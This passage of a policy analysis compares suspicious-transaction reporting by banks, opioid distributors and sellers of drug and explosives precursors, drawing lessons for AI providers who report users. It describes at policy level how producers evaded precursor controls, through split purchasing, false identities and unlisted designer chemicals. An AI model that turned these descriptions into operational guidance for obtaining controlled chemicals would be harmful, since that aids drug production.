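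Takáts concludes from the formula that fines should fall as the harm from laundering grows, because the government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway, which already puts more pressure on the bank to report. Lower reporting costs also reduce the highest useful fine, and if reporting costs too little compared with monitoring, no fine can make the bank both monitor and report selectively. A Thomson Reuters commentary warns that AI is about to increase the number of bank filings dramatically. An AI provider that generated its reports automatically would have the same problem, since each extra report would cost it almost nothing.

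### What the bank reports show

Takáts's evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions seemed to be filing to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But much else changed in American law enforcement after September 2001, and the prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence.

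Two Italian studies are more informative, though they disagree. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the supervisor had followed up with some action, from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. High-quality reports increased as well as poor ones, which suggests that pressure did not merely make banks file unfounded reports.

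dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the years from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased while missed cases declined. In their model, a bank deters launderers best by setting its threshold where the gap between a guilty customer's chance of a report and an innocent one's is widest. If launderers are rare, that threshold still catches a lot of innocent people. So a noisy system may be doing what the government wants. The weak point is that the study infers the fall in missed cases from the model, since nobody can count laundering that nobody found.

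The Italian results do not rule out crying wolf elsewhere, because the banks that Gara and colleagues studied may have faced only moderate pressure, too little to make reports lose their value. The study also cites earlier research comparing the Netherlands and the United States after both gave banks more discretion. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, where supervisors preferred harsh sanctions.

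According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, nineteen large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of these reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and its measure misses any report that an investigator reads without contacting the bank. Even after human review, the chat service in the example above would send the police about as many reports in a year as these nineteen banks filed.

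The number of suspicious activity reports filed nationally rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN. FinCEN also reports that in 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, interprets the 11.7% figure as the latest in a series of yearly declines in the reports' value.

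The 88.6% figure is a poor measure of precision, because investigators search the database for people they already suspect, and the larger the database, the more likely they are to find something. If banks reported every customer, the figure would approach 100% even though the reports singled out nobody. A better measure would be the share of reports that help an investigation. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes give a rough idea of that share. In 2025, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the national total, named subjects of those programmes. For international terrorism, the number was 636, about one report in 7,500. These shares underestimate how many reports are useful, because other agencies use the reports too and an old report may become important years later.

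Nobody has a reliable figure for how useful the reports are. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports help. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of the users who responded found the data valuable, but FinCEN acknowledges that the low response rate may limit the conclusions that can be drawn. The evidence suggests that many reports do not help, but some investigations do begin with one, so it does not support the extreme case in Takáts's model, in which reports are worthless.

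### Opioid distributors and the missing reports

American opioid distributors reported too little. Federal rules required them to run a system for detecting suspicious orders of controlled drugs and to report those orders to the DEA. The definition of a suspicious order, quoted in Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call*, covers orders of unusual size or frequency and orders "deviating substantially from a normal pattern". Like the rule on extraordinary quantities of drug precursors, it does not require the seller to know what the buyer intends.

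Masters Pharmaceuticals sold drugs in bulk to pharmacies across the country. According to a case summary by Midpage (2017), it had promised the DEA a better monitoring system after an earlier settlement. Its computer program held unusual orders, and employees were supposed to contact or visit the pharmacy, look at its records and report any order that still seemed suspicious. In 2013, the DEA accused the company of failing to report or properly investigate hundreds of suspicious orders of the painkiller oxycodone. The agency later revoked the company's registration to sell controlled drugs.

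Masters challenged the decision in a federal appeals court and lost. Justia's summary of *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017) says the court accepted the DEA's view that any order held by the program was presumptively suspicious, and that employees had rarely done the investigation needed to clear it. The software had therefore worked, and the failure was in the human review. An outsider cannot easily tell whether reviewers who dismiss most alerts are careful or just want to ship the goods.

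Reporting a pharmacy could lose a distributor a large customer, which gave distributors a reason to dismiss alerts. Takáts's model, which sets the bank's fee for a transfer at zero, leaves out this reason. If the lost profit is included in the cost of a report, a distributor must face a larger fine or a higher chance of discovery before it will report. Distributors also could not easily justify dismissing alerts by pointing to a low base rate. Diversion of opioids had risen substantially since the early 2000s, so an unusually large order was much more likely to involve wrongdoing than an ordinary purchase of hair products.

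Discovery was also unlikely. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* concluded that the DEA did not collect enough data to detect diversion in time. The Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) quotes the inspector general's finding that the DEA's system for suspicious orders had captured them "from very few registrants". A regulator that receives few reports cannot tell from the reports alone whether suspicious orders are rare or sellers are failing to report them.

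The distributors complained that the rules were vague. After the Masters ruling, Hull (2018) wrote in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the industry still wanted the DEA to clarify them. Analysis Group, a consultancy, noted that the agency had added little guidance in nearly 50 years. Vague rules may explain disagreements about borderline orders, but they are a weak defence for Masters, whose own software had held the orders in question.

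### Remedies for each failure

A remedy for over-reporting can make under-reporting worse, and the reverse is also true. Takáts suggests discouraging excessive reports by charging banks a fee for each one, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. For opioid distributors, a fee would have been one more reason not to report. The right remedy for AI providers therefore depends on which failure is more likely. A provider earns little from an ordinary chat user compared with what a distributor earns from a pharmacy that orders drugs in bulk, so it has less reason to protect a suspicious customer. Providers would be more likely to over-report if the law imposed a large fine for every missed attacker, but some might hardly look for attackers if the law imposed a duty to report and nobody inspected them.

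One way to reduce over-reporting is to judge firms on their effort instead of fining them for each missed case. Gara and colleagues describe an extension of Takáts's model in which lower fines are enough because a supervisor can assess how hard a bank tries. Takáts also proposes a "safe harbour", a period in which banks that report well face no fines. The EU already judges chemical sellers partly on effort, by requiring them to have reasonable detection procedures.

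Another is to include more information in each report. The American Bankers Association wants banks to be able to mark their highest-priority reports, which would make Takáts's assumption that the government learns only whether a bank reported less accurate. The marks would stop being useful if banks put them on everything. The association also complains that a bank typically hears nothing after filing. The IRS has announced a programme to tell financial institutions how it uses their reports and what to include in them. Such feedback could teach staff which suspicions were worth reporting, which a clerk who reports a precursor purchase might never learn.

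Fixed thresholds avoid the need for judgement but can produce even more reports. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a limit set in 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from the previous ten years. Adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number filed by at least 90% a year. But the limit also leads some criminals to split their deposits to stay under it, which banks can report as suspicious. A limit on chemical purchases could expose split purchases in the same way, if someone can see the purchases together.

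To detect under-reporting, a regulator needs evidence beyond the firm's own reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019), the inspector general recommended that all reports of suspicious orders go to DEA headquarters. That would make it easier to notice a distributor that never sends any. The presumption in the Masters case also helps, since a firm that must investigate every held order before clearing it should have records to show an inspector. For an AI provider, an inspector could reread a random sample of the flagged conversations that its staff had dismissed. This would reveal careless reviewing, but not attackers the filter had never flagged.

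Employees may know about failures that an inspector would miss. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses the case for paying insiders who reveal serious breaches of the money laundering rules at financial institutions. FinCEN has run a whistleblower programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025. It will not invite applications for rewards until it has finished writing the programme's rules.

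## What studies of methamphetamine precursor laws found

Researchers can check whether a precursor law reduced the supply of a drug, because when a drug becomes scarce, its price rises, dealers dilute it and fewer users end up in hospital. Bank reports are harder to evaluate because nobody can count the money launderers they deter. Most of these researchers have studied methamphetamine in the United States, where the federal government has repeatedly tightened its rules on the two main precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, since 1989.

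### Measuring a hidden market

Ordinary policing is hard to evaluate because police make more raids where there are more drugs. An abrupt change, such as a law that takes effect on a known date or the closure of a large supplier, is easier to evaluate. In the most common design, an interrupted time series, researchers extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened after the change. If hospital admissions for methamphetamine drop suddenly while those for heroin stay level, a general change in hospitals or policing is unlikely to be the cause.

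The comparison can still mislead if something else happens at the same time. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* and judged seven to be at high risk of this problem. Legislators also tend to act when a problem is at its worst and may be about to ease anyway. American police were already finding fewer methamphetamine laboratories in early 2004, before most states restricted cold medicine sales.

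The number of laboratories that police find is an imperfect measure of how many exist, because it also depends on how likely police are to find each one. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, give the example of a law that halves the number of laboratories but makes police 10% more likely to find each one. Discoveries then fall to 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of their earlier level, a drop of 45%, although the number of laboratories has dropped by 50%. The error is small in this example, but a tracking system meant to help police find laboratories could raise the count even while the number of laboratories fell.

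Cleanup funding also affects the count of laboratories. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), the DEA paid to clean up laboratories, which gave local police a reason to report them. The fund was empty for several months in 2011, so that year's count is probably too low.

### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995, US authorities disrupted the supply of precursors by closing suppliers that had diverted them to drug producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

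The market recovered quickly. The price was back to normal after four months, and Giommoni and colleagues report that purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although felony arrests for methamphetamine had halved.

The closures had a large effect because producers depended on very few sources. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by The Oregonian, reports that only nine factories worldwide made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that success came from "a highly concentrated input supply market" and might be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources.

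In 2007, Mexican authorities closed a pharmaceutical company that was supplying drug producers. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and by 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35%. But Mexico was also tightening its laws. It had restricted pseudoephedrine in 2005, began requiring prescriptions for precursors in September 2007 and banned them in 2008. The studies attribute much more of the decline to the closure than to the prescription rule or the ban, but that split is uncertain because the changes came so close together.

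### Successive federal rules

James K. Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu used time series to compare hospital admissions before and after several federal rules. Cunningham's team later did the same for methamphetamine purity in the continental United States. The table gives their results as Giommoni and colleagues report them.

| Year in force | What the rule covered | Hospital admissions in California | Purity | Recovery |
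|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk precursors, with sales records at wholesalers | Down 35% | Down 17 points | Purity began to rise after three years |
| 1995 | Some over-the-counter ephedrine products, with closer oversight of suppliers | Down 48% | Down 68 points | Admissions began to rise after six months |
| 1996 | Products that combined a precursor with other medicines | No change | No change | None needed |
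| 1997 | Second phase of the 1996 law | Down 53% | Down 29 points | Admissions began to rise after a year |

The rules that worked seem to have restricted something large producers needed, whereas those producers made little use of the products covered in 1996. Dobkin and colleagues write that each federal rule led producers to switch to whatever source remained unregulated, until many domestic laboratories relied on ordinary cold medicines. A further rule in 2000 lowered the amounts a shop could sell without extra controls. It had no measurable benefit, and one study found that methamphetamine became purer and cheaper afterwards.

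For 1995, Cunningham's team credited a federal rule with a 48% fall in Californian hospital admissions and a 68-point fall in purity. Dobkin and Nicosia credited the closures of the same year with falls of 50% and 70 points. The two teams were almost certainly measuring the same shortage, but Giommoni and colleagues count it as two successes. These data cannot show how much of the shortage came from the rule and how much from the raids.

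Results from Canada raise another doubt about the method. Canada regulated producers, distributors and buyers of precursors in three phases in 2003 and 2004. The purity of American methamphetamine rose by about 16 points after the first phase and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Canadian hospital admissions rose by about a fifth after each of the last two phases. Mexican producers may have filled the gap left by Canadian suppliers with a purer product, as the review suggests. The method may also credit laws with changes that would have happened without them, which would make some of the successes doubtful too.

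A large share of the favourable evidence comes from Cunningham's team. Giommoni devoted a separate review to twelve studies led by Cunningham. Their most remarkable result is that after the United States began regulating a cocaine-processing chemical in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the following years. Giommoni and colleagues want confirmation from other countries, because every country imports its cocaine from South America and a real shortage should have appeared in all of them.

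The previous systematic review, published by McKetin and colleagues in 2011, covered only methamphetamine in North America. Giommoni and colleagues reviewed more than twice as many studies and added heroin, cocaine, Australia and the Czech Republic. They classed 14 of 37 interventions as effective. The 14 were both of the company closures, five of the ten rules on wholesale trade and seven of the 25 on retail sales. They did not average the results because the laws and outcome measures differed too much. Their count treats either a fall in the number of laboratories or a fall in drug use as a success, although a law can reduce the number of laboratories without reducing drug use.

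### Fewer laboratories but just as much methamphetamine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted retail sales of cold medicines containing the precursors. Most combined a limit on purchases with storage out of customers' reach and a check of identification, and 24 required a logbook. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one. This design is called difference-in-differences, and in its simplest form it is

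effect = change in states with a new law − change in states without one

Subtracting the second change removes any trend that all the states shared, such as the national decline that had already begun. The full model also included a separate trend for each state.

The laws reduced the number of laboratories discovered by 36%, or about five a month in a state that had averaged 14. The decline did not begin before the laws took effect, and there was no sign of a rebound in the first year. Small and medium-sized laboratories accounted for most of the decline. The number of the largest laboratories fell by an estimated 22%, which could have been due to chance.

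The laws had little detectable effect on the price, purity or use of methamphetamine. Estimates of the change in the average price of a gram, initially $49, ranged from a $2 fall to a $3 rise depending on the version of the model, and none was distinguishable from zero. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines stayed the same, and this estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth. Tests on hospital patients and arrests for drug offences also showed no clear change, though these estimates were less precise.

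One possible explanation is that the comparison was faulty. Several national retail chains had announced that they would apply the restrictions everywhere from about August 2005, so shoppers in states without a law may have faced limits too. Dobkin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 22 states that had acted before then, and again found far fewer laboratories and no change in use.

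Dobkin and colleagues think it more likely that methamphetamine from elsewhere replaced the local product. According to the DEA, small and medium-sized American laboratories supplied only about 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in the country in 2004. Freylejer and Orr (2023), as summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that the laws more than doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the Mexican border, which cancelled most of the effect on prices. In their model, prices still rose by 30% to 55%, an increase that Dobkin and colleagues did not find. The two studies agree that imports grew but differ on how fully they replaced the lost production.

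The laws still had some benefits. Home laboratories catch fire, poison the buildings they are in and leave toxic waste behind. GAO reports that these laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, and that Tennessee alone placed 1,625 children from such homes in foster care in five years. Children near a laboratory are safer when its users switch to an imported drug, even though the users are no healthier. However, d'Este (2021) found that thefts, burglaries and assaults rose by about 3% after the state laws.

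### Electronic tracking and split purchasing

American police reported over 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number then more than doubled by 2010. By the end of 2012, 19 states had responded with electronic tracking that could block a sale, mostly through NPLEx, a logbook that pharmacies share. Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription for any product containing pseudoephedrine.

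Tracking enforced the limits. In 2011, NPLEx blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, roughly one for every 36 it allowed. But the number of laboratories rose in the three states that had used tracking the longest. In Kentucky, police reported 442 laboratory incidents in 2008, the year tracking began, and 1,758 in 2011. In Tennessee, the figure rose from 903 in 2006 to 2,326.

Federal and local officials blamed a simpler way of producing small amounts and the spread of split purchasing. Organisers recruited people, including students, elderly people and homeless people, to buy the permitted amount at several pharmacies, then pooled what they bought. A box that cost $7 or less could be worth $30 to $100 to a producer, so the organisers could afford to pay the recruits.

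False identification made the problem worse. In 2012, a routine traffic stop led police in Tennessee to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Prosecutors also began to trust the records less, and some wanted a witness or surveillance before bringing charges.

These figures do not prove that tracking was useless, because laboratories were increasing across the South and Midwest and GAO could not tell how many there would have been without it. Tracking might also have helped police find more of them. In one case, officers in Tennessee set the system to alert them when a person they already suspected bought pseudoephedrine, and discovered that this person was supplying a producer in Mississippi. Some other officials found suspects through informants, hotlines and traffic stops,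 and used the records only afterwards, for evidence.

Officials in Indiana and Tennessee said that blocking sales also made investigations slower and more laborious. Both states had earlier used systems that recorded purchases over the limit without stopping them. The buyer had then committed an offence, which gave police a name and grounds for a search warrant. NPLEx blocked the purchase, so no offence took place. An AI provider deciding whether to ban a suspicious user immediately would face a similar choice between stopping that person and learning what they intend.

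### Queensland's pharmacy system

The Australian state of Queensland introduced an electronic record of pseudoephedrine sales, Project STOP, in 2005. Ferris and colleagues (2016) found that the rate at which police detected laboratories declined at first, rose significantly once 90% of pharmacies had joined, and then levelled off. Mazerolle and colleagues (2017) found no significant change in arrests for producing drugs, but 88 more arrests for supplying them.

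The number of laboratories found is hard to interpret, because more detections could mean that the system was helping police or that it was failing to stop producers. Treatment admissions are a better guide because they depend less on police work. They rose after the system began, declined slowly after new restrictions on pseudoephedrine in 2006, then rose again when Queensland made the reporting of sales compulsory in 2008. Recording sales is unlikely to have caused more people to seek treatment, so other changes were probably involved. The researchers mention new production methods, different police practices and imports.

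### Requiring a prescription

Requiring a prescription makes split purchasing much harder, because each recruit has to persuade a doctor. Laboratory incidents in Mississippi fell by 66% from their peak after the state began requiring prescriptions in July 2010. In Oregon, incidents fell by almost 63% from 2004 to 2005, before the state's prescription law took effect, and continued to fall afterwards.

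Researchers disagree about how much of this decline the prescription rule caused. Neighbouring states without such a rule also saw large declines, including 94% in Washington between 2005 and 2011. After adjusting for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico, GAO estimated that Oregon's rate fell by more than 90% following the law. James Cunningham's team found no effect in Oregon, perhaps because so few laboratories were left. GAO attributed the disagreement to differences in the models and data.

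The evidence for Mississippi is better. An unrelated team, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, compared the state with a weighted combination of other states chosen to match its earlier record, known as a "synthetic" Mississippi. They estimated that the law reduced laboratory seizures by 77%, but found no evidence that the price of methamphetamine changed. They concluded that the law was unlikely to affect use much because production could move to other states.

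Buyers also went to neighbouring states for pseudoephedrine. Customers with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that used NPLEx. Local investigators thought that a substantial proportion were buying for laboratories, though many may have had colds. In Oregon, whenever police could trace the pseudoephedrine found at a laboratory, it had come from a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama later closed this route by requiring prescriptions from some or all out-of-state customers.

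The stricter rule burdened honest customers. The number of pseudoephedrine packages sold or prescribed in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. GAO could not estimate how this affected people with colds, though the state's pharmacy board had received no complaints. Sales of the main substitute medicine did not rise. Many of the packages no longer sold may never have gone to people with colds, or those people may have gone without or shopped across the border.

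### Production moves abroad

Small producers lost market share to large ones. Midgette and Reuter (2024) attribute the rise in American methamphetamine deaths to the shift to large operations in Mexico, which made the drug stronger, cheaper and more available. Precursor laws were one cause of this shift, because the retail laws removed some of the Mexican producers' competitors, but those producers already had a large share of the market.

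The Czech Republic, where small producers had long supplied the market, had a similar experience after it tightened its rules on cold medicines in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in methamphetamine arrests or in poisonings treated in hospital. Organised groups became more involved and obtained precursors from neighbouring countries with looser rules.

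Displacement can reach much further than the next country. According to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, Australian authorities say that about 70% of the methamphetamine they seize now comes from North America. According to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), global seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the amount of precursors intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC attributes the declines to larger laboratories, moves to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of a laboratory. Seizures depend on police effort as well as supply, but these figures give no sign that controls have made the drug scarce.

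Total trade volume can hide such changes. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia research institute, found that the overall volume of shipments had been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, the sending companies and the types of chemicals had all changed.

The market for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, may recently have had a supply shock. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate for fentanyl had dropped by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov and colleagues (2026) combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions among users and suggested a major disruption in supply. The University of Maryland, where some of them work, announced that Chinese restrictions on precursors were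 the most likely reason, but the paper described the disruption only as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists other explanations, including help for drug users and the possibility that many of those at highest risk had already died.

### Chemicals that no list covers

Producers can also switch to a chemical that isn't yet controlled. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020) found that European producers of amphetamine and MDMA relied almost exclusively on such "designer precursors". Over about ten years, amphetamine producers had replaced one controlled precursor with three designer ones in succession, while their output apparently continued to grow. Adding a substance to the EU's legal list took 12 to 15 months, and chemists could often develop a replacement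 in less time.

The old controls had succeeded in making it hard for producers to divert the main precursors from lawful trade, and the Commission expected producers to return to those chemicals at once if it relaxed the rules. But this success also helped to create a trade in designer precursors, which suspicious transaction reports cannot expose. These chemicals usually have no lawful use, so the companies that make them most likely know what they are for and, as the Commission observed, will never report their customers.

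Reports are better suited to solvents and other auxiliary chemicals, which honest companies sell in bulk. The Commission judged that controls on these chemicals had failed, because drug producers need only a tiny part of the trade and a few careless or corrupt sellers can supply it. For the main chemical used to turn morphine into heroin, the illegal share is about 0.01% of world trade, the same base rate as in the earlier chemical example, where about 99% of reports were false.

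In 2013, the EU tried to deal with unlisted chemicals through "catch-all" rules, which let authorities stop a shipment of any substance intended for drug production. Most countries did not or could not use the rules, mainly because it was unclear what counted as sufficient evidence.

### Limits, closures and reports

None of these studies isolates the effect of suspicious transaction reports. Giommoni and colleagues found that nearly all of them treat a regulation as a single package, even though it may combine storage rules, limits, records and police access. Dobkin and colleagues had difficulty separating the parts of American state laws because states tended to adopt them together. McBride and colleagues (2011) separated the effects of state and federal law, attributing a 48% fall in small laboratories to state restrictions and a further 33% fall to the federal limit on purchases, but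 both measures restrict sales.

The fall in home laboratories was therefore due mainly to the limits and the checks that supported them. The federal retail rules did not require pharmacists to report suspicious customers. The logbooks may have contributed a little, since some police departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly, but Dobkin and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal.

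Reports may have mattered more in the wholesale trade. The closures of 1995 and 2007 preceded some of the largest falls in drug use, and the authorities must have learned which companies to investigate. A report from an honest supplier or the sales records that wholesalers had to keep from 1989 could have helped, but the studies do not show whether either did.

Testing this would require places with similar limits but different amounts of reporting. Queensland's 2008 change does not qualify, because it concerned records of all sales, not reports of suspicious ones. The EU looks more promising, since its members share precursor regulations but differ greatly in how many suspicious transactions their companies report. A comparison would have to allow for the size of each country's chemical industry and drug trade. The Commission noted these differences in its evaluation, but found no rigorous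 way to estimate the value of the drugs its rules had kept off the market.

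## What cases and audits of explosives precursors show

For some bomb plots, unlike for the methamphetamine laws, readers can use court records and official inquiries to follow a single report from the person who noticed something to the officers who dealt with it.

### A student in Texas

In early 2011, Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student living in Lubbock, Texas, ordered a chemical from Carolina Biological Supply, a company in North Carolina. He asked for it to be delivered to a freight company, where he would collect it. The supplier reported the order to the FBI because of this request, according to *Tripping Up Terrorists* (2012), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

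The freight company, Con-way, also became suspicious of the order. It sent the parcel back and called the Lubbock police, while the other company told the FBI. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Con-way as saying that the shipment matched the profiles in its security protocols and did not seem to fit any known commercial use.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Aldawsari falsely told the supplier that he was associated with a university and wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research". Annoyed by further questions, he cancelled the order and later emailed himself instructions for making the chemical. If the supplier had turned him away without reporting him, he might well have continued without that supplier.

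CBS News' *Texas bomb plot* reports that Aldawsari had given his real name and telephone numbers, so the FBI could find him easily. Agents put him under surveillance and searched his apartment twice. They found other chemicals, laboratory equipment and a journal suggesting that he had been planning an attack for years. They arrested him on 23 February, about three weeks after the supplier's report. A jury convicted him in 2012, and he received a life sentence.

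The companies' reports appear decisive, and the local US Attorney credited "reports from the public" with uncovering the plot, but the public record is incomplete. The FBI searched the apartment under a surveillance law that requires probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Davis (2014) wrote for the appeals court in *USA v. Khalid Aldawsari* that classified material met this test, although the trial evidence showed no foreign involvement. Outsiders cannot know what else that material contained.

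The reports also came late. Aldawsari had bought two other ingredients in December 2010, and by the time of his arrest he had nearly everything he needed. The supplier knew whom to call because of Operation Tripwire, a voluntary programme in which the FBI asks businesses to watch for signs of terrorism. A day after the arrest, Good Morning America reported that FBI headquarters had told its field offices to contact businesses again and make sure they were still alert.

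### A storage depot in England

In a British case from 2004, the authorities knew about the plot before anyone reported a chemical. *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a parliamentary review by the Intelligence and Security Committee, describes the investigation, Operation Crevice. MI5, the domestic security service, was watching a network in Luton that it suspected of sending money and supplies to al-Qaeda. In early February 2004, MI5 learned from new intelligence that some of the people involved were planning a bombing, probably in Britain. One of them, Omar Khyam, became a top MI5 target.

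On 20 February, staff at a storage depot called the police anti-terrorist hotline because they were suspicious of a large bag of fertiliser that someone had been storing there since 11 November. Police visited the same day and obtained the rental agreement. The discovery confirmed what MI5 had already heard and showed that Khyam had the means to carry out an attack as well as the intention.

The call probably made the rest of the investigation much safer, though it did not uncover the plot. Without the call, MI5 might still have found the depot by following Khyam, but possibly too late. MI5 replaced the fertiliser with a harmless substance and kept listening. Two days after the call, it heard Khyam discussing a shopping centre and a nightclub as possible targets. MI5 could not be sure the group had no other fertiliser, and when the plotters began talking about leaving the country, it decided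 not to wait any longer. Police arrested the main suspects between 29 March and 1 April, and a jury later convicted five men.

More than three months after the fertiliser arrived, the depot's staff noticed how a customer was storing it. Reporting rules for precursors focus on the sale, but landlords, carriers and storage companies may see more of what a buyer does afterwards.

The case also shows how many other leads an agency may have to weigh against a shopkeeper's report about an odd customer. Operation Crevice took 34,000 hours of surveillance and 45,000 hours of monitoring and transcription, and it turned up more than 4,000 telephone contacts, most of them innocent. MI5 saw Khyam meet Mohammed Siddique Khan and Shazad Tanweer, who with two others killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005. MI5 had classed Khan as a "desirable" target, below the "essential" ones, and it repeatedly gave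 the follow-up work lower priority as new plots emerged.

### A list of names in Norway

Anders Breivik killed 77 people on 22 July 2011, with a bomb in Oslo and then in a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Norway's security service had received his name more than seven months earlier.

The name came from a customs official. Norway had joined Global Shield, an international project in which customs authorities monitored trade in 14 chemicals. The finance minister's letter to parliament, Finansdepartementet's *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortinget, Den særskilte komite* (2011), explains that the project concentrated on exports and that Norwegian customs chose to check imports too. Customs noticed that a private individual, not Breivik, had bought one of the chemicals from a Polish company. The official then searched a register of foreign payments and found 41 people in Norway who had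 paid the same company in 2010. Breivik had made one payment, of 121.22 kroner (about $20), on 22 November. The register did not record what he had bought.

Customs sent the list to the security service, PST, on 3 December 2010. PST looked up the importer that day and found nothing, but it did not check the 41 names. It had no guidelines for handling information from Global Shield, and its sections had not settled who should do the work. The email was archived in March 2011, and PST closed the matter in May without taking any action.

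After the attack, NewsInEnglish.no's *'Attacks could have been prevented'* (2011) reported that a confidential document on Global Shield suggested better coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have stopped Breivik. The finance minister replied that the document did not say this. It said only that the bombing showed the need for a coordinated effort.

PST later reconstructed what a check of the 41 people on the list would have found. By the spring of 2011, 22 of them appeared in police registers. Three had entries connected with explosives, including a 15-year-old whom police had charged after he set off a small explosive. Breivik's entries were an old fine for graffiti, a conviction for drink-driving on a moped, a dropped financial case and licences for two guns. Twelve others on the list also owned guns legally. An officer with time for only a few visits would reasonably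 have started with other people.

Even a visit to Breivik that winter would probably have achieved little. He was living with his mother in Oslo and had not yet rented the farm where he made the bomb. PST could not have searched the home on the evidence it had, and he had prepared for police attention. PST therefore concluded that the list would not realistically have exposed him.

PST was judging its own conduct, but an independent inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reached a fairly similar conclusion in 2012. It found that PST could have become aware of Breivik with better ways of working and a broader focus, but saw no grounds for claiming that PST "could and should have averted the attacks". The two disagreed more about the rules. PST thought it had no basis for a full entry on Breivik in its intelligence register, and a temporary entry would have expired after four months. The commission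 thought the rules had allowed PST to register the tip.

A later report might have been much more useful. Breivik bought fertiliser in May 2011, when he was living on the farm and there was a lot for a visitor to notice. PST already had a project to visit exporters of sensitive goods. If it had set up something similar for fertiliser sellers and asked them to report customers who seemed odd, PST thinks it "not unlikely" that the purchase would have led to a report, and perhaps to a visit that exposed him. This is speculation, and PST did not examine how the sale went. But a seller's report in May would have linked one person to a known product, while the December list gave 41 names without saying what they had bought.

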